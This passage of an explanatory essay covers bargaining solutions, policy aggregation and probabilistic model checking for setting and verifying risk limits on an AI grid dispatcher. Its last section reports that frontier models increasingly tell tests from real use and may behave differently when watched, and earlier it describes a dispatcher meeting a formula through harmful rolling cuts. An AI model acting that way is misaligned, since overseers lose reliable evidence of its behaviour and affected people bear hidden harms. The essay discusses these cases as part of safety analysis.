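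Nash's formula responds to percentage changes in utility. Moving from an equal split to a one-third share lowers the cautious party's utility by 18%, because its first pounds matter most, while the other party's utility rises by a third. More generally, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when parties bargain over riskless outcomes, a party does better under both solutions if its opponent becomes more risk averse.

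On the grid, the relevant gamble is whether talks will succeed. The hospitals' utilities imply that they would rather accept B than gamble between A and no deal, unless the chance of A is above two thirds. Bolder hospitals might gamble at any chance above 44%, which would mean valuing B at 0.4 instead of 0.6. Nash's solution would then give them 30% A and 70% B, lowering the risk from 10 to 7.3 in 10,000.

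The cautious hospitals therefore have a reason to understate how much they value B. If they claim to value it at 0.4, they get a deal that is really worth 0.69 to them instead of 0.6. But understating it too much can backfire. If they claim 0.3, a mixture of A and C appears better for both parties than B. Nash's solution then uses C 37.5% of the time, which raises the risk to 38 in 10,000 and leaves the hospitals with 0.56.

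Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied bargaining in which both parties can misreport their attitudes to risk. When two parties divide a single good under Nash's solution, each does best to claim the least cautious attitude it can, whatever the other does. They end up with equal shares, so the more cautious party is no longer penalised. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed the division of several goods. According to Kıbrıs, such games have similar outcomes under many bargaining rules, which is another reason not to expect the choice of formula to matter too much. Unlike the median with single-peaked preferences, none of the three solutions makes honesty the best strategy.

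### When caution helps

The pattern can reverse when a deal is itself risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered deals that might leave a party worse off than no deal. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such a deal.

Suppose the operator would save £40m a year with setting B and can pay the hospitals for their consent. Setting B would expose the hospitals to a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a blackout costing them £5bn, an average loss of £5m a year. Without a deal they would face no such risk. If the hospitals are risk neutral, the operator pays them £22.5m a year under Nash's solution, which leaves each side £17.5m better off. If they weigh large losses three times as heavily, the payment rises to about £27.5m.

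Whether caution helps people in the bargaining therefore depends on what happens if they reach no deal. If the AI system would stay off and the region would be safe, people who fear an accident can hold out for better protection. If they would be left in danger, the same fear pushes them to accept a worse deal. A region that wants a cautious specification should make the safe state the default, because otherwise the formula will give a worse deal to the people the specification is meant to protect.

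Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the link between willingness to take risks and bargaining strength depends on attitudes to very bad outcomes, especially a breakdown of talks. A party can be more cautious than another about every gamble that excludes those outcomes and still be the stronger bargainer. Hospitals could therefore be strict about blackouts and still bargain strongly, provided they aren't afraid of talks breaking down.

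The result also depends on the theory of risk. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) replace expected utility with a theory in which people distort probabilities, somewhat as they do in Buchak's theory. In this model, a party's level of caution doesn't affect the outcome if both parties are risk averse, but becoming more cautious raises a party's share if both like risk. Osborne finds that when parties don't know each other's attitudes to risk, one of them may want to seem more cautious than it is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* shows that caution can also help a party when the two sides take turns making offers, even if both have full information and follow expected utility theory.

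### Bargaining with private information

Nash assumed that each party knows the other's preferences. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dropped this assumption in 1972. They treated each kind of person a party might turn out to be almost as a separate bargainer, and gave it a weight equal to its probability. Suppose the operator thinks the hospitals are equally likely to value B at 0.6 or 0.4. The region would then maximise

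operator's gain × (cautious hospitals' gain)^½ × (bold hospitals' gain)^½

If both kinds of hospital must get the same deal, that deal is about 12% A and 88% B, with a risk of 8.9 in 10,000. A hospital gains nothing by lying about which kind it is, because the deal doesn't depend on the answer.

Private information can also prevent good deals. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy if the buyer and seller keep their valuations private, either might value the good more, and both are free to refuse.

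On the grid, the hospitals could sell their consent to a move from A to B. Suppose the move is worth between £0 and £30m to the operator and costs the hospitals between £0 and £30m, with every value equally likely. Under the best possible rule, they make a deal only if the operator's gain exceeds the hospitals' cost by at least £7.5m. About 44% of worthwhile deals therefore fail, but these are the less valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains. If A is the default, a failed deal means lost savings rather than extra blackouts.

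*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) studies a mediator who doesn't know the parties' utilities and learns only the direction in which each party wants to move a proposal. Hospitals would find it easier to give a direction than to answer a question about gambles between A and no deal, though they could still lie.

### Bargaining over what a controller learns

A real dispatcher would choose among thousands of actions as demand and weather change, so nobody could list its possible policies as A, B and C. Developers can train such a dispatcher by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each stakeholder has a separate reward. By training policies with different weights on these rewards, developers can trace the trade-off frontier, which consists of the Pareto-efficient policies,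 and then look for the bargaining solution on it. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for methods that do this in a reasonable number of steps, using existing data.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, point out that the whole frontier is usually too large to compute, and that it gives decision-makers no guidance on which policy to choose. They instead look for a few policies that do well under a whole family of formulas:

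((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which selects the same deal as Nash's solution if no deal is worth 0 to everyone. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off party counts, which gives equal gains on the grid. The number of policies needed to score close to the best for every p depends on the range of the rewards and the accuracy required, but not on the number of stakeholders. In a public-health example, three policies were enough to reach at least 60% of the best possible score for every p. On the grid, setting B alone reaches at least 94%, so the operator and the hospitals could choose it without agreeing on p.

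Developers must also decide whether to apply the formula to each run of the system or to the average over many runs, because the average can be fair even if one side gets very little in some years.

All these methods need rewards with a meaningful scale or zero point. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object that developers often infer rewards from behaviour, which can't reveal the scale or the zero point. They propose scoring a policy by the share of all possible policies that a stakeholder likes less. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the controller takes each action in each situation, and these points form a geometric shape. If a stakeholder prefers a policy to those in 70% of the shape's volume, its score is 70%, whatever units the stakeholder's rewards are in.

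There is provably always a policy that every stakeholder likes at least as well as about 37% of all policies, however many stakeholders there are. The policy at the centre of the shape formed by all policies meets this guarantee, but an algorithm can often do better by searching for the highest percentage that everyone can reach at once.

The possible mixtures of the three settings form a triangle. The fairest point by this measure is 98% B and 2% C, which both parties prefer to 64% of all mixtures. Its blackout risk is 11.8 in 10,000, higher than under any of the three bargaining solutions, because the method ignores what happens without a deal and how strongly the hospitals dislike C.

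The result also depends on which actions developers list. If the operator added an exact copy of setting C, more of the possible mixtures would be bad for the hospitals, so a deal with more C would look fairer to them. The solution would move to about 71% B and 29% C, tripling the risk to 36 in 10,000. The operator should not control the list, as with the veto rules.

Alamdari and colleagues tested their method on a simulated inspector who could check only one of five warehouses at a time. In one test, each of five stakeholders cared about a different warehouse. On a scale from 0 (equal) to 1, inequality in the stakeholders' results was 0.02 under the new method and 0.44 when the inspector maximised the sum of their rewards, a policy that almost ignored one stakeholder. But the stakeholders' rewards were on randomly different scales, which was bound to make a simple sum unfair. The test also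 didn't include a policy trained to maximise Nash's product, so it doesn't show that the new method is better than bargaining.

### Bargaining or a weighted sum

A simpler approach is to add the parties' utilities. With equal weights, the totals are 1.1 for setting A, 1.3 for B and 1.0 for C, so the sum also selects B. Harsanyi's theorem requires this kind of weighted sum, and developers already use such sums. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that stakeholders give to different goals and uses the result to guide how donor hearts are allocated.

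Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2024) argues that bargaining solutions are irrational for a group. If two people want one indivisible item, Nash's solution is to toss a coin, which it ranks above giving the item to either person. But no one who follows expected utility theory can strictly prefer a lottery to all its possible outcomes. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also finds both solutions inconsistent with rational group preferences.

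The objection is weaker for the grid than for the indivisible item. A coin toss for the item leaves one person with nothing, but if the grid operator draws a setting at random each day, both parties get close to their agreed share every year. A region can reasonably prefer this to running the same setting every day.

Peitler's own proposal is to rescale each party's utilities so that no deal is worth 0 and its best possible deal is worth 1, and then add them up. The result also depends on the fallback, but it switches from B to A once the hospitals' no-deal value rises above about 0.43, whereas Nash's solution moves gradually from B towards A. A small error in estimating the no-deal value could therefore change the blackout risk tenfold.

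Maximising the sum of utilities can also sacrifice a minority's interests. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared this with maximising the product of utilities in a small simulation of AI-written statements. No group had grounds to block the policy that maximised the product, however polarised the participants were, but the policy that maximised the sum became easy to block as polarisation grew.

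The main moral objection to bargaining is that it rewards power. Parties get better deals if they have a good fallback or can wait. Suppose the operator and the hospitals take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and each round of delay reduces the money's value by 1% for the operator and 3% for the hospitals. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the operator gets about three quarters of the money, regardless of who makes the first offer. A clinic without generators, which most needs a strict limit, would be in the weakest position to demand one.

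Bargaining solutions also use only utilities and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs reports that this has been criticized because two problems with the same numbers must have the same solution, even if one is about profits and the other about deaths. INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* notes that if a solution used only the order of people's preferences, two people who both want more cake could get different shares only if one would fare worse without a deal.

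One reply is that ignoring power can make an agreement worthless. Suppose the hospitals valued having no deal at 0.65. An unweighted sum would still select B, which is worth only 0.6 to them. They would do better to walk out, and a region that wanted their cooperation would have to force them to stay. All three bargaining solutions leave each party at least as well off as without a deal.

An arbitrator doesn't have to base the bargain on the parties' actual power. The region can choose a safe default, ban threats and give everyone the same deadline. Only the advantages that remain will then affect the formula's result. This works if the region has authority over all the parties, as it does on the grid. It works less well between countries or rival AI companies, where nobody can impose a default and the strongest party may prefer no deal.

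Even a fair default protects only the parties who take part in the bargaining, which excludes patients on ventilators at home. The region should therefore rule out any deal that exceeds its separate limit on individual risk before the bargaining starts.

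## Writing the agreed level into a specification and checking it

Votes, mixtures and bargains all produce a risk limit stated in ordinary language, which a gatekeeper can't check. Suppose the region adopts the median answer of its seven residents, so the chance of a major blackout must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. Setting A's estimated risk is exactly 1 in 10,000, so it just passes. Engineers must then turn the limit into a formula and show that the dispatch system satisfies it.

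### From a sentence to a formula

The plainest formula limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state:

P(major blackout within 8,760 hours) ≤ 0.0001

A state is a snapshot of the world model at one hour, including demand, the weather and which power stations are working. Engineers label every state that counts as a major blackout, so any mistake in the label carries over into the limit.

Spread evenly over the year, the limit comes to about 1.1 in 100 million per hour. The specification should still state the yearly figure, because the risk may vary from hour to hour. If nearly all the danger fell in 100 icy hours, each of them could carry a risk of 1 in a million without exceeding the yearly limit, but that is 88 times the hourly limit.

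When a power station fails, the dispatcher must also rebuild the spare capacity without causing a blackout. Engineers call this a reach-avoid requirement because the system must reach a goal while avoiding a hazard.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for requirements of both kinds. On the grid, they could read:

P≤0.0001 [ F≤8760 blackout ]

P≥0.999 [ ¬blackout U≤2 restored ]

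| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P≤0.0001 [ … ] | The statement in brackets has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 |
| F≤8760 | At some point within 8,760 hourly steps, which is one year |
| blackout | The grid is in a state labelled as a major blackout |
| P≥0.999 [ … ] | The statement in brackets has a probability of at least 99.9% |
| ¬ | Not |
| U≤2 | The condition on the left holds until the one on the right comes true, which happens within two steps |
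| restored | Spare capacity is back at its normal level |

The upper formula is the residents' limit. The lower one applies whenever a station has just failed. It requires at least a 99.9% chance that the grid restores its spare capacity within two hours, with no major blackout before then.

A model checker is a program that works out whether a formula holds for a given model and policy. *The P operator*, from the manual for the model checker PRISM, explains how to write these formulas. If engineers replace the limit with "=?", PRISM reports the probability itself. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out that this one result also determines whether any other limit on the same event is met. The region could therefore change its limit without another check. If a model has several starting states, a limit must hold from all of them,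 so the region has to decide whether the year may begin on an icy evening with two stations already out of action.

A yearly limit lets the dispatcher run a high risk for an hour, as long as such hours are rare. A nested formula can forbid this, for example by requiring that the grid almost always stay in states from which the chance of a blackout within a day is below 1 in 1,000. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, show that this can call for a different policy from the one that best avoids the hazard. In their example, that policy has a 1/2 chance of staying in acceptably safe states throughout, while another has a 2/3 chance.

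Policies that meet nested limits are harder to find. Ohlmann and colleagues give an algorithm for one class of nested limits, but it is guaranteed to succeed only if some policy could meet every limit by some margin. No known algorithm covers all safety formulas in PCTL. Linear programming can efficiently find a policy for several plain limits joined by "and", so a region should probably use plain limits where it can.

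Some requirements concern a whole fleet of devices. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (Fu and Dubey, 2026) writes a reach-avoid requirement as two probability constraints and tests its method on charging electric cars. Suppose there must be a 95% probability that at least 90% of 1,000 cars are charged by 7 a.m. A controller that charges exactly 90% on average would miss this target nearly half the time. The paper's method adds a safety margin of 4.4 standard deviations, which raises the required average to about 93.5% if the cars behave independently.

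This margin works for any probability distribution, but it becomes very large for rare events. For a limit of 1.1 in 100 million per hour, it would exceed 9,000 standard deviations. To show that blackouts are that rare, engineers need to know much more about how blackouts happen.

### Splitting the limit among hazards

Different teams may be responsible for different causes of a blackout. The region could allow a yearly risk of 5 in 100,000 from equipment failures, 3 in 100,000 from storms and 2 in 100,000 from sabotage. The chance that at least one of these events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

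P(equipment or storm or sabotage) ≤ 0.00005 + 0.00003 + 0.00002 = 0.0001

To see why, imagine 100,000 possible years. Equipment failure causes a blackout in five of them, a storm in three and sabotage in two. If these are all different years, ten years have a blackout. If a storm and an equipment failure each cause a blackout in the same year, the sum includes that year twice, and fewer than ten years have a blackout. In the extreme case, every year with a storm or sabotage blackout also has an equipment blackout, and only five years have a blackout. The sum is therefore an upper bound however the hazards are linked.

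Each team must still account for the links when it estimates its own share. If equipment fails more often in storms, the equipment team has to include stormy days in its estimate. At least one team also has to count the blackouts that happen only when a storm and a fault coincide.

A fixed split can reject a system that is safe enough overall. A dispatcher with risks of 6, 1 and 1 in 100,000 is well within the total limit but breaks the limit for equipment. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which one risk may rise if others fall by at least as much. The region could apply this principle by letting engineers move part of the limit from one cause to another.

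### Why testing alone takes 30,000 years

The operator might hope to prove the system safe by running it and counting blackouts. If the yearly risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of n years without a blackout would be 0.9999ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than that, the operator needs enough failure-free years to bring this chance down to 5%:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

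A single blackout during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 years. Ten years without a blackout would show only that the yearly risk is below about 26%, which wouldn't rule out even setting C's risk of 1 in 100.

A computer that simulated a year of operation every minute would need only three weeks to simulate about 30,000 years. But the simulated years count as evidence only if the simulator reproduces the real grid's behavior accurately, including its rarest failures.

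### What a proof assumes instead

A model checker calculates the probability of a blackout from the probabilities of the steps that lead to one, so nobody has to wait for blackouts to happen. Suppose a major blackout happens only if a large power station fails, the reserve doesn't start, and the emergency system that disconnects some customers to save the rest doesn't work. If a large station fails once a year and each safeguard fails 1 time in 100, the yearly risk is about 1 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. About 300 trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a safeguard fails no more than 1 time in 100.

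The saving depends on there being no other route to a major blackout and on the safeguards failing independently. If the cold weather that stops the reserve also makes the emergency system fail 1 time in 10, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities can therefore greatly underestimate the risk if their failures are linked. Adding the probabilities of different hazards can't underestimate the total risk, even if the hazards are linked.

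Engineers accept such assumptions for many well-understood machines. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) surveys applications of probabilistic model checking to airbags, pacemakers, railways and satellites. Engineers can also use this method to assess safety integrity levels, the acceptable failure rates that underlie many technical standards.

The strict limit leaves little room for error in the model. With a one-in-a-million chance of a model error each hour, the guarantee in the first example left a possible failure rate of almost 0.9% a year, about 90 times the residents' limit. If the region reserved half the limit for model errors, the chance of one would have to be below 6 in a billion each hour. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) studies how to find controllers for systems whose exact dynamics are unknown. But its convergence guarantees are asymptotic,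 so an operator can't use them to show that a particular finite dataset is enough.

### Combining several parties' specifications

The parties could also write their own specifications and have engineers combine them. ARIA asked researchers for ways to merge reach-avoid specifications into one function that scores everything the system might do over time.

Suppose the hospitals require a blackout risk of at most 1 in 10,000, and the operator requires a saving of at least £20m a year. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives a conjunction that can't be satisfied, because setting A meets only the first, setting B meets only the second, and no mixture of settings meets both.

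Engineers can then rank the requirements. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines a prioritised safety specification, which sorts rules into priority levels and gives each rule a weight. Minimum-violation methods search for the policy that breaks the rules least, measured by these priorities and weights. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) gives the example of a car that should stay in the right lane and avoid obstacles while driving to its destination. If something blocks the lane, the car may have to leave it briefly.

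Another approach scores a policy by its worst weighted margin. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) uses this kind of score. The weights can't turn a failure into a pass, but they affect which failing policy comes closest to passing. In the last two rows of the table, an extra 1 in 10,000 of risk counts the same as a £1m shortfall in savings.

| Rule | Time at setting B | Blackout risk | Saving |
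|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | No policy qualifies | | |
| Risk limit first | 0% | 1 in 10,000 | £10m |
| Saving first | 33% | 4 in 10,000 | £20m |
| Smallest total violation | 33% | 4 in 10,000 | £20m |
| Best worst margin | 26% | 3.3 in 10,000 | £17.7m |

The choice of rule and the choice of weights can each quadruple the risk. The smallest-total rule would select setting A instead if an extra 1 in 10,000 of risk counted for more than £3.3m, which is equivalent to valuing a major blackout at £33.3bn. An interviewer needed to ask Owen about that figure. Engineers who choose the weights themselves would be deciding the value of avoiding a blackout for the whole region.

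*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023), which ARIA cited, describes a way to combine tasks that a system has learned separately. The system has a score for each action under each task. It uses the lower score when it must do both tasks and the higher score when either task will do, so it needs no further training to combine them.

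Leahy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safe path. A minimum-violation path reaches the goal while crossing as few unwanted regions as possible. A prioritised-safety path stays out of certain regions altogether, even if this means a long detour or never reaching the goal. They enforce the order of priority among regions with penalties, each a fixed multiple of the next lower one. In a deterministic environment, that multiple is roughly the number of extra steps the system will take to avoid a worse region. Hospitals that were promised absolute priority should therefore ask how large the multiple is, because it limits how far the system will detour to avoid them.

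The proofs also assume that the result of every action is certain, which isn't true on a grid. When results depend on chance, the lower of two scores can be too optimistic. One policy might be best at avoiding storm blackouts and another at preventing sabotage, with no single policy matching the first on blackouts and the second on sabotage.

ARIA also cited *Pareto Fronts for Compositionally Solving String Diagrams of Parity Games* (Watanabe, 2024), which splits a large mathematical game into parts, records the best achievable combinations of results for each part, and then joins the parts. The method could inspire ways to check a national grid piece by piece, but it doesn't settle disputes between parties, because its several objectives come from splitting up one overall goal.

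Whatever rule the region chooses, someone should know before the system breaks a requirement. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a vehicle planner that first tries to satisfy every rule and looks for the least bad violation only if it can't. The paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verifier approve manoeuvres that break a rule. A grid would need approval within minutes, and a safe fallback in case nobody answers.

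### How the specification drifts from the agreement

A dispatcher can satisfy the formula in ways the residents never intended. It could prevent major blackouts by cutting power to 5,000 homes at a time for two hours on 200 evenings a year. The plan would pass because none of these cuts counts as a major blackout, even though someone in those homes may depend on a ventilator. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that an AI system's probability of harm can be low under one definition of the event and high under another. If each conversation with a chatbot has a 1 in a million chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of a million independent conversations causes harm is 63%.

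To catch omissions, the region should translate the formula back into plain language and ask the participants to confirm it before it takes effect. It should also show them examples of what the formula permits, such as the year with 200 evening cuts. If they reject one of these examples, engineers can add the missing harm to the formula. The hospitals and patients' advocates should choose some of the examples, because the operator has little reason to look for ones that would embarrass it. ARIA planned software in which AI assistants would help people review specifications and spot-check a sample of possible courses of events.

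The specification needs a safety margin because the world model may contain errors. One way to add a margin is to apply the limit to the upper end of the engineers' uncertainty range. If that upper end is 2 in 10,000 for setting A, the setting fails, and the operator must add spare capacity or collect better data. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin that covers changes in the source of the risk, weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that don't work as expected. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' thresholds often omit such margins.

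Adding a margin can also count the same uncertainty twice. Some residents may have asked for 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 because they distrusted the engineers' estimates. If the engineers then add a tenfold margin for the same uncertainty, these residents will pay for a system much safer than they wanted. The region can avoid this by asking residents to assume the stated probability is exact and telling them the engineers will add the margin.

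A limit on each system doesn't cap the national total, as the earlier example of 14 regions showed. A country could keep a register of systems and divide a yearly limit of 1 in 1,000 equally among ten regional ones. Adding an eleventh would then mean reducing the others' shares. The sum of the shares is still an upper bound on the national risk even if all ten systems run the same software.

This total doesn't capture the danger of shared software. Ten systems that failed independently would almost never all fail in the same year, but if they share a flaw, the chance of ten blackouts at once could be as high as 1 in 10,000. A country that considers ten simultaneous blackouts worse than ten separate ones needs a stricter limit on simultaneous failures, just as a steeper F-N line sets a stricter limit on accidents that kill many people. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers' safety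 frameworks usually judge risks one at a time and rarely explain how to add them up.

Circumstances also change after the vote. Batteries become cheaper, attackers gain better tools and more patients are treated at home. The specification should therefore set a review date, perhaps every two years, and list events that trigger an earlier review, including a major blackout. Suppose engineers were 95% sure that the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000 and thought there was a 5% chance that it was 1 in 100. After a blackout in the first year, the probability of the higher figure would rise to 84%.

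Reviewers should not wait for a blackout to reveal an error, and years without one are only weak evidence that the model is right. They should also check events that happen more often, such as the reserve failing to start. If it fails 5 times in 100 attempts and the model assumed 1, they will soon know that the model is wrong. The specification should name a cautious setting that applies if nobody completes the review on time. Otherwise, a party that prefers the old limit could keep it by delaying the review.

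### Frontier models in 2026

Risk estimation is much less mature for general-purpose AI than for power grids. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best methods. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace transfer poorly because they require people to identify the possible failures in advance. Engineers can largely do this for a power grid, but a general-purpose model can fail or be misused in too many ways to list.

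Researchers are trying two main approaches to estimating risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into steps and estimates how much AI changes the frequency, success rate and damage of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to cyberattacks, using estimates from both human experts and language models. Jackson and colleagues have instead proposed a network of linked causes and defences to estimate whether a threat crosses a risk threshold. They say that most current models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Even a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be linked.

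Small errors also build up over a long attack. If each of 32 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 52% of the time. Tests of a model's skill may not be accurate enough to distinguish a 95% success rate per step from a 98% one.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to put companies' thresholds on a common scale of expected harm. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, so a model could cross one but not the other. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold.

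Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised this cost by 1% would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The total includes spending on defence, so it isn't directly comparable with the $1 billion in damage from a single incident specified in California's law. The estimates of how much AI adds are even weaker, because Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative attack volumes and success rates themselves. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they base the threshold on the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm.

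Testing is also less reliable for these models than for a reserve generator. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a simulation, even 30,000 simulated years without a failure would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

A numerical limit is easier to apply when a frontier model works behind a gatekeeper in a narrow role. For example, if the model can affect a power grid only by proposing dispatch plans, engineers don't have to predict everything it might do.
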